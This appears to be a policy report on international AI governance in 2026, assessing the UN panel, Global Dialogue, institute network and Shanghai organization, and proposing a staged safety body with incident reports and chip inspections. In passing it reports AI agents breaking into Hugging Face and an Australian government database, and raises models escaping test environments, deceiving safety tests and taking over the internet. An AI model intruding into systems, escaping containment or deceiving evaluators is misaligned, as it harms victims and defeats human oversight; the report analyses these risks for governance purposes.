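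The politics changed within months. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. That December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new purpose is narrower, because a body can measure what a model does without taking a position on how much danger is acceptable. This may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

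Some institutes have access to models before release, which no UN body has. The American center signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But an executive order in June put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the government's early access to new models. The center's parent agency only has to be consulted, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new system would include the center's tests.

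Like the test ban commission in Vienna, the network does technical work without a treaty in force. But the commission can detect an explosion without the help of the country responsible, while an institute can examine an unreleased model only if the company, or a government with power over the company, hands it over.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write one summary report a year and may add shorter briefs. They assess existing research and do not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their remit. The resolution gives them no right to demand information from companies or governments.

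The Assembly adopted this resolution by consensus in August 2025, but by February 2026 the United States was calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It asked for a recorded vote on the proposed panel members. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. The American objection alone could have stopped the appointments under the consensus rule used in the autonomous weapons talks.

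The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from 37 countries and include two Americans and two Chinese. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. In that report, the panel (2026) warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, it may be too late. The panel also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

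The AI panel worked much faster than the panels it was modeled on. The climate panel takes six to seven years to produce a report and the biodiversity panel takes about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI panel published a brief on the incident within about two months, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. The brief concluded that stopping this one incident does not show that people can reliably control such agents, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Working this fast meant less outside review. The other panels' longer cycles give experts time to check several drafts, while the AI panel released its brief in an unedited version.

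Critics are more worried about the panel's independence. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, but the founding resolution does not require anyone to publish those disclosures. The report also criticizes safety tests that developers run on their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves outside control. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

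The panel's funding became a bigger problem in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The Assembly helped create this weakness by giving the panel no budget of its own and encouraging donations. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks the donors and says that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". Regular funding from member states would be safer, though the United States would probably object to paying.

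The panel is better protected from governments. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", whereas governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, and richer countries refused. Line-by-line approval can weaken a text, but it also makes the findings harder for governments to disown. The AI panel lacks that advantage, so a government that dislikes its report can ignore it.

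The closest historical parallel to the AI panel is the ozone treaty's expert panels, which also gave every government the same account of a technical problem. But the AI panel reports to a meeting that has no binding rules, whereas the ozone treaty's members could tighten theirs within months when the experts reported that faster cuts were possible.

### The Global Dialogue

That meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lasts no more than two days a year. The first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

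The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. They wrote it under their own authority, so no delegation could block it the way Russia blocked wording on autonomous weapons. The summary binds nobody, and governments can say that it does not represent their views.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found agreement: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries' resources, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Control of frontier models is not among them, although safe and trustworthy AI had its own session in Geneva. In the consultations before the meeting, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, which helps explain the omission. A designer who wants the dialogue to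 grow into a safety organization would therefore have to change what most of its members want from it.

The Internet Governance Forum, which also has no power to decide anything, is a close match. But it could limit itself to discussion because others were already running the internet. No international organization does the equivalent work for frontier AI.

The second dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a harder job than the first, whose co-chairs could describe disagreements. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The Center on International Cooperation's review of the first session, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), acknowledges that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also pushes it toward the lowest common denominator.

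The General Assembly has not scheduled a third dialogue. It may decide the future of the dialogue and the panel during the session that starts in September 2027. The February vote suggests that supporters could easily renew them over American objections, but a vote would not bring American money or cooperation.

### China's organization in Shanghai

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create it on July 16, 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. Early reports described the organization's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance in AI, but did not explain how members would vote, what they would pay or how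 many had to ratify the agreement.

Tanner and colleagues report that specialists at a private meeting a week later called the organization more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said that few African countries were taking part. The claim about African countries seems wrong, since they make up about a third of the signatories. The "optics" criticism is hard to judge so soon after the signing. Participants also suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Anyone can download those models without joining the organization.

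The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The Shanghai organization includes China, but even if its other 28 signatories owned all of the remaining 10 percent, it would cover only a quarter of the total. The network of institutes, which includes the United States but not China, covers between 75 and 85 percent. Neither body could support a limit on training that both countries would trust.

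Coverage matters less if the organization's main task is to spread AI to poorer countries. It then most resembles the UN's technology funds, whose donors gained little from giving. China, however, has commercial and diplomatic reasons to pay, because countries that learn to use Chinese models may keep using them. The money is therefore more likely to arrive, but the recipients would depend heavily on one supplier.

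The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It has 24 signatories, many of which want assurances that they will keep their access to American models after Washington temporarily cut off two of Anthropic's. Tanner and colleagues quote some participants who fear that the two groups will entrench a division into American and Chinese camps.

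### Two political initiatives from November 2026

More than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on November 23, according to Xinhua. Its Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity asks for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The call gives no negotiator a mandate. The Secretary-General wants a framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start talks.

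A week later Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), that Britain would pursue a Manchester Compact as president of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated these international principles should come before a British law on AI.

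The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States, China, India and the European Union, and are few enough to bargain seriously. It normally works by consensus, but in November 2025 its leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that the United States, which had boycotted the meeting, opposed. Britain could also go ahead without the United States, but a compact on frontier AI would then lose most of its value. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so somebody else would have to collect the disclosures and arrange the independent checks after the British presidency ends.

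Human control is the easiest part of the compact for every government to accept, as Trump and Xi showed in Shenzhen when they endorsed it for major military operations. Disclosure would be a better test, because a government can be caught failing to disclose.

### Ratings on the six decisions

The ratings in the table measure how well each design suits the body's present task. A forum does not score badly for lacking inspectors if inspection is not part of its task. The table omits the Bridgetown call and the Manchester Compact because neither has yet produced a body.

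| Decision | UN panel | Global Dialogue | Shanghai organization | Institute network | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Good: one clear task, with no policy advice | Fair: seven broad topics, but a specific job for 2027 | Poor: "cooperation and global governance" could mean almost anything | Good: measuring and testing models | Poor: each host picks the subject |
| Members | Good: experts from 37 countries, including the US and China | Fair: open to all, but the US keeps its distance | Fair: enough to share technology, too few to limit it | Fair: has the US but not China | Fair: both powers signed in 2023, but the US refused in 2025 |
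| Decision rule | Fair: broad consensus, with little record of dissent | Fair: co-chairs can write a summary alone, but shared positions need agreement | Unclear: early reports gave no voting rule | Good: members can join tests without waiting for everyone | Fair: a refusal to sign does not stop the others |
| Evidence | Poor: no right to company data | Fair: receives the panel's reports but cannot check them | Unclear: no announced system for gathering evidence | Fair: some institutes test unreleased models, if companies agree | Fair: the safety report reviews research but cannot demand data |
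| Inducements | Fair: free analysis for states without experts | Fair: a voice for small states, but little money yet | Fair: China has reasons to help, but has made few firm commitments | Fair: shared methods save work | Poor: publicity, which governments can get elsewhere |
| Upkeep | Poor: relies on donors and borrowed staff | Poor: only one more meeting scheduled | Unclear: early reports did not mention dues | Fair: national budgets pay, but governments can change the purpose | Poor: no permanent staff or budget |

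The panel has the clearest mandate but depends on what others choose to publish, while the institutes have the best evidence but can lose it when one government changes its policy. Both would benefit if the institutes gave the panel their test results, including those that companies would prefer not to publish, and the panel passed the findings on to countries outside the network. Companies would have to agree to this exchange, or governments would have to require it.

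### What a forum without powers can do

Defenders of these bodies argue that binding rules need groundwork, because governments cannot negotiate a limit on a danger until they agree on what it is and what to call it, and officials who have never met are unlikely to begin by agreeing to inspections. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls the dialogue a rare chance to revive cooperation as other opportunities shrink. It also welcomes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, because a small group of Western countries has usually dominated such forums. Several participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe thought Geneva had given developing countries their first real opportunity to influence the rules.

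Some evidence supports the defenders' argument. Participants at the same meeting said that the risk categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and risks to whole systems) now appear in Chinese AI law and influence how officials there track risks. If that is right, reports that began at a British summit changed how a rival government describes the problem, although nobody could force that government to change. The speakers were anonymous, but lawyers can check the claim against the published laws.

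The older cases give the defenders less support. The ozone experts' assessments led to tighter limits because governments already had a treaty to revise. The Internet Governance Forum has produced no binding rules in twenty years, though it was not founded to make them.

These forums also take up officials' time. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments could attend a G7 summit, the dialogue, two other UN meetings on technology in Geneva, a conference in Shanghai and the Pax Silica meeting in Washington. A large foreign ministry can cover them all, but a small one may have only two or three people who understand AI. A government that does not want rules can also cite its attendance at these meetings as proof that it takes the risks seriously.

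In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN should lead and that governments need a shared framework for evaluating frontier models. The second dialogue could plausibly achieve a smaller success in May by producing a common definition of a serious AI incident. The United States and China have not published a definition for their own incident channel.

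## Choosing a mandate for a global AI safety organization

A common definition of a serious AI incident would be of little use unless somebody collected the reports, which is only one of the jobs proposed for a new body. *International AI Institutions*, a review from a legal research institute, covers 49 proposals. Most of them recommend one or more of a handful of mandates, but a designer also has to consider having no global body at all. The table shows what each option would need in order to work.

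| Mandate | States that must join | What it checks | Secrets exposed | After a breach | Failure it risks repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and incident reports | A few dozen, though the US and China would add most of the value | Whether reports match logs and outside evidence | Security flaws, for a time | The body publishes the omission | The biological convention's patchy annual reports |
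| Certifying national regulators | The largest markets | Laws, staff and a sample of case files | Few, since regulators keep company files | The country loses its certificate and some of its markets | Dubai in 2012, which left members under two sets of rules |
| Inspection agency | The US, China and other hosts of large data centers | Declared sites, chips and training runs | Site layouts and some training records | Members decide on penalties | The biological protocol, which critics faulted for failing to prove what no visit could prove |
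| Limit on training | The US and China at the start, then every state with many chips | Size of runs, location of chips, perhaps research | The most, including training methods | Members shut the site down or impose sanctions | The atomic plan of 1946 |
| Several bodies, no center | Different states in each | Whatever each body covers | Depends on the body | Possibly nobody acts | The Global Partnership on AI, which duplicated its host's work |
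| National law and bilateral deals | The US and China | Whatever each lets the other see | Only the other party sees them | The injured side leaves the deal | The test ban, where each power cites the other's refusal |

### Reports and certificates

A body for science and incident reports could start with whichever governments wanted one. According to the review, Mulgan and others proposed such a body, the Global AI Observatory, in 2023. It would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of crucial AI systems, help countries draft laws, and publish a yearly report. When a faulty part causes an airliner to crash in one country, airlines elsewhere check that part. Governments could similarly check other models for the same fault after a model breaks out of its test environment.

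However, companies hold most of the evidence. Bak-Coleman and others, also cited in the review, warn that restricted data makes digital technologies harder to study than the climate. The July attack on Hugging Face had a victim who could complain, but if a model deceives its own developer's safety tests, nobody outside the company may ever know. The body would need national laws that require developers to report. Without them, it would mostly learn what the press had already published.

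A certifying body would assess national regulators, which would oversee the companies themselves, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed such a body, whose members would close their markets to AI from countries without its certificate. Its staff would not have to assess every new model, and a company in a certified country could sell in every member's market once it satisfied its own regulator.

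Even a respected regulator can approve a dangerous product. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, most countries had relied on approval from the American aviation authority, which had left much of the checking to Boeing. American oversight of frontier AI depends even more on the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A global organization that certified national oversight would have to either fail the United States, which has most of the world's frontier computing, or lower its standard until the accord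 passed.

### Inspectors and training limits

The main reason to create an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is that governments want their own evidence when they distrust each other's regulators. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. An agency's staff and board could also ask for stronger powers after a failure, as the IAEA's did after it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

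*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that neither China nor the United States would agree to international AI inspections. According to the paper, China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. Inspectors could partly meet China's objection by counting chips and measuring training runs without examining the models themselves. The United States would be harder to persuade. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors mostly check countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would mostly check the two countries that lead in AI.

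Some researchers think inspection without limits on AI development would be far too weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. People could keep using today's systems, but the restrictions would last until developers could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without catastrophic risk. The argument is strong if one uncontrolled system could cause human extinction, because a body that studies accidents afterward would then offer no protection.

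The most serious political objection to a limit is that it would lock in the competitors' current ranking. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. A threat might start negotiations, but it would not settle who keeps which advantage, a question that also divided Washington and Moscow in 1946. A training limit would also have to fall as methods improved, so inspectors would need more intrusive powers every year.

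### Many bodies, or none

Several overlapping bodies would reduce the harm any one government could do by refusing to take part. They can also start quickly, because some of their work doesn't require a treaty. For example, IFP, a Washington research group, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification and on guidelines for automated AI research, which is the use of AI systems to help build better AI.

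This arrangement could fail in an emergency. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's new national cyber center coordinated the response, and the country later reformed its emergency procedures. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the attack changed very little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared plan. An attack by AI agents could cause the same confusion if five bodies were studying AI and none was responsible for acting.

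The main argument for relying on bilateral deals is that an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger without involving 190 other governments. The UN panel estimates that the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar deal in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate a whole class of ground-launched missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and inspected each other's bases without an international organization.

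That treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. European countries within range of such missiles had no vote in that decision. Other countries would be just as dependent on a Chinese-American AI deal, and might not see the evidence behind it. Australia has an interest in that evidence because an OpenAI agent got into one of its government databases.

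### What the pacing proposals ask for

IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would include a limit on how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

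Amodei's position on a complete pause is less clear. The November essay called such a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but on December 7 *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause that was verifiable and included China. The two statements are compatible if Amodei thinks that condition cannot yet be met. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe an earlier Anthropic proposal similarly, as a pause that works only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

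Most of these proposals give an international organization little to do.

- The employees want verification tools but do not say which body should run them, at least in the passages that commentators quote.
- Amodei would leave the checking to independent groups such as METR and the diplomacy to governments.
- The White House accord leaves the work to the companies' own controls, auditors and boards.
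- IFP would have the US-China dialogue write guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.
- Britain's Manchester Compact calls for disclosure and independent checks, so somebody would have to receive the disclosures and choose the checkers.
- Guterres wants common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, which would give an international body the most work.

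An international body would be most useful where these plans involve more than one country. Evaluators chosen by Anthropic might satisfy the American government, but China would want some say in who the evaluators were and what they had to report. The body could keep a list of evaluators acceptable to both countries and set the form of their reports, even if it employed no inspectors.

To slow AI development, companies and governments would first have to agree on what to slow. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht points out that a standard could concern models' abilities, computing power, or how a company divides its resources between research and products. Leicht also expects trouble from the US government, because Trump has shown no interest and some people think the president could use antitrust law against companies that coordinate.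 China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer thinks that reaction reflects current rivalry and could change once Chinese companies see serious risks in their own models.

Beijing has other reasons for suspicion. In his September essay, Amodei promises extra time for safety without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and his November essay would keep export controls on chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Together with pacing, these controls look rather like Baruch's timetable of 1946, though there are good security arguments for them. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* adds that a closed group will struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy, and that a biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten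 people regardless of their governments' alliances.

### Before a crisis or after one

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can end the deadlock. They argue that lasting international rules have more often followed disasters than foresight, because a disaster makes inaction harder to sustain and temporarily weakens vetoes. They recommend that governments draft treaties before the next disaster, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give national AI institutes a formal role in emergencies.

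Amodei fears that an AI disaster may be too large to learn from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, and the range shows how uncertain it is.

Past crises give some support to both arguments.

| Shock | What was ready | What followed |
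|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | No plan that both powers would accept | No agreement on control |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The IAEA and its guidelines on accident reports and assistance | Two treaties in five months |
| Iraq's nuclear program, exposed in 1991 | The IAEA's staff and board | A stronger inspection agreement in 1997 |
| Anthrax letters in the US, 2001 | The 218-page biological protocol | The US tried to end the talks two months later |
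| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | A stronger board in 2009, then new bank capital rules |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization and its emergency rules | An agreement in 2025 that states still cannot ratify |

Preparing before a crisis probably saves time. Governments moved fastest after Chernobyl and the financial crisis, and both times they had institutions to build on. The Chernobyl treaties also drew on guidelines that experts had written in 1984 and 1985, when governments were unwilling to make them binding.

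A crisis does not create agreement. The anthrax letters killed five people weeks after the United States had rejected a finished protocol on biological weapons, but American officials did not reconsider, because they thought the protocol would not have stopped such an attack. After the financial crisis, by contrast, every large economy was losing money from the same cause. Wilkinson and colleagues expect similar conditions to matter for AI, so a disaster in one country could lead to blame instead of a treaty.

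The ozone treaty is a partial exception to the idea that governments agree on rules only after a disaster. Governments adopted its framework in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The discovery added urgency to the talks on binding limits, and with the framework already in place, governments agreed on those limits in 1987 without waiting for a disaster.

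The Hugging Face attack was a small test of the same idea. By the end of September, the Security Council had met, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, and the White House had reached its accord. These steps came quickly, but none of them limits what a company may build. The new channel might have been more specific if a definition of an incident had been prepared beforehand.

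Verification tools also take years to prepare. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo wants engineers to build them before there is a deal, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974, the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they did not ratify it until 1990, after the experiment had helped them agree on how to check compliance.

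### A mandate in stages

Suppose 30 governments, including Australia, Britain, Japan and Kenya, set up an AI safety organization in 2027. The United States and China stay out at first. The founding text describes three stages and a condition for starting each.

| Stage | What members do | Condition for starting | Sign that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and shared evaluation | Report serious incidents within 72 hours and repeat one another's safety tests | Thirty governments accept one definition of an incident | After two years, most reports repeat what the press has published |
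| Declarations | List AI data centers above 10 megawatts, with owners and numbers of chips, every three months | The US and China take part, and participants hold at least 85 percent of frontier computing | Chip counts do not match sales, and governments ignore questions about the difference |
| Visits | Let inspectors count chips and compare computer logs with declarations | Inspectors find planted errors in trials, and companies' secrets stay safe | Hosts keep postponing visits, or show inspectors only idle sites |

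In the first stage, an attack like the one on the Australian database would produce a report even though the company responsible was American. Other members could search their own systems for the same pattern of access. They would get OpenAI's logs only if the company had signed a contract with the organization or the US government shared them. National institutes would run the same tests on the same open model and work out why their results differed. A government that hid an incident would lose access to the other members' reports until it supplied its own.

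Both great powers need to declare their sites, because a list without those sites would leave out nearly everything that matters. They might agree to declarations sooner than to visits, since satellites can already find most sites above 10 megawatts.

The lists would be useful once staff compared them with other records. If a country declares 3 million chips and manufacturers report selling it 3.6 million, the organization would ask about the other 600,000. If the country then shows that 300,000 have worn out and 100,000 sit in buildings too small to declare, 200,000 remain unexplained. If those were all H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks, so the organization would have a specific reason to request more information. The gap would not prove that there is a hidden site, because the sales records could be wrong.

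Visits should begin with trials modeled on the 1988 experiment. An American company and a Chinese one would each offer a site and plant a few false entries in the site's declaration, and inspectors from both countries would look for them. If the inspectors missed most of the errors, the inspection method would need more work. If they found the errors but also learned how a company trains its models, managed access would need stricter rules. Once regular visits began, members would treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach and could suspend chip sales to the site until inspectors got in.

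A limit on training would still require a separate treaty, but the negotiators would start with several years of chip records and some inspectors both sides had already met.

### When a first step becomes a substitute

Critics of modest mandates have good evidence that a first step can become the only one. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging voluntary reports in 1987 and still have no inspectors. A government can point to such a system when asked to accept stronger measures, and the officials who run it may prefer to protect what they have. An AI company could likewise cite its incident reports as a reason to avoid inspection.

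The International Civil Aviation Organization's safety audits of national regulators were voluntary and confidential when they began in the mid-1990s. They became compulsory in 1999, and members later agreed to publish the results. One reason was that the United States had been assessing foreign regulators itself since 1992 and restricting airlines from countries that failed. Governments faced an audit anyway, so an international one was often the better choice.

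There is no comparable pressure to report AI incidents yet. The European Union or another large market could create some by requiring outside evaluation of every frontier model it admits, which would give companies a reason to want a single international evaluation. Without such pressure, reporting would probably remain voluntary and incomplete, as the critics argue.

The case against starting at all would be stronger if governments were close to a better treaty. No such treaty is in sight in December 2026, so a reporting system isn't displacing one. That could change after a serious incident. The founding text should therefore schedule a vote on declarations within 18 months and let willing members negotiate a stronger treaty at any time, using the organization's staff and records. Members that wanted to stop at incident reports could then do so without holding back the others.
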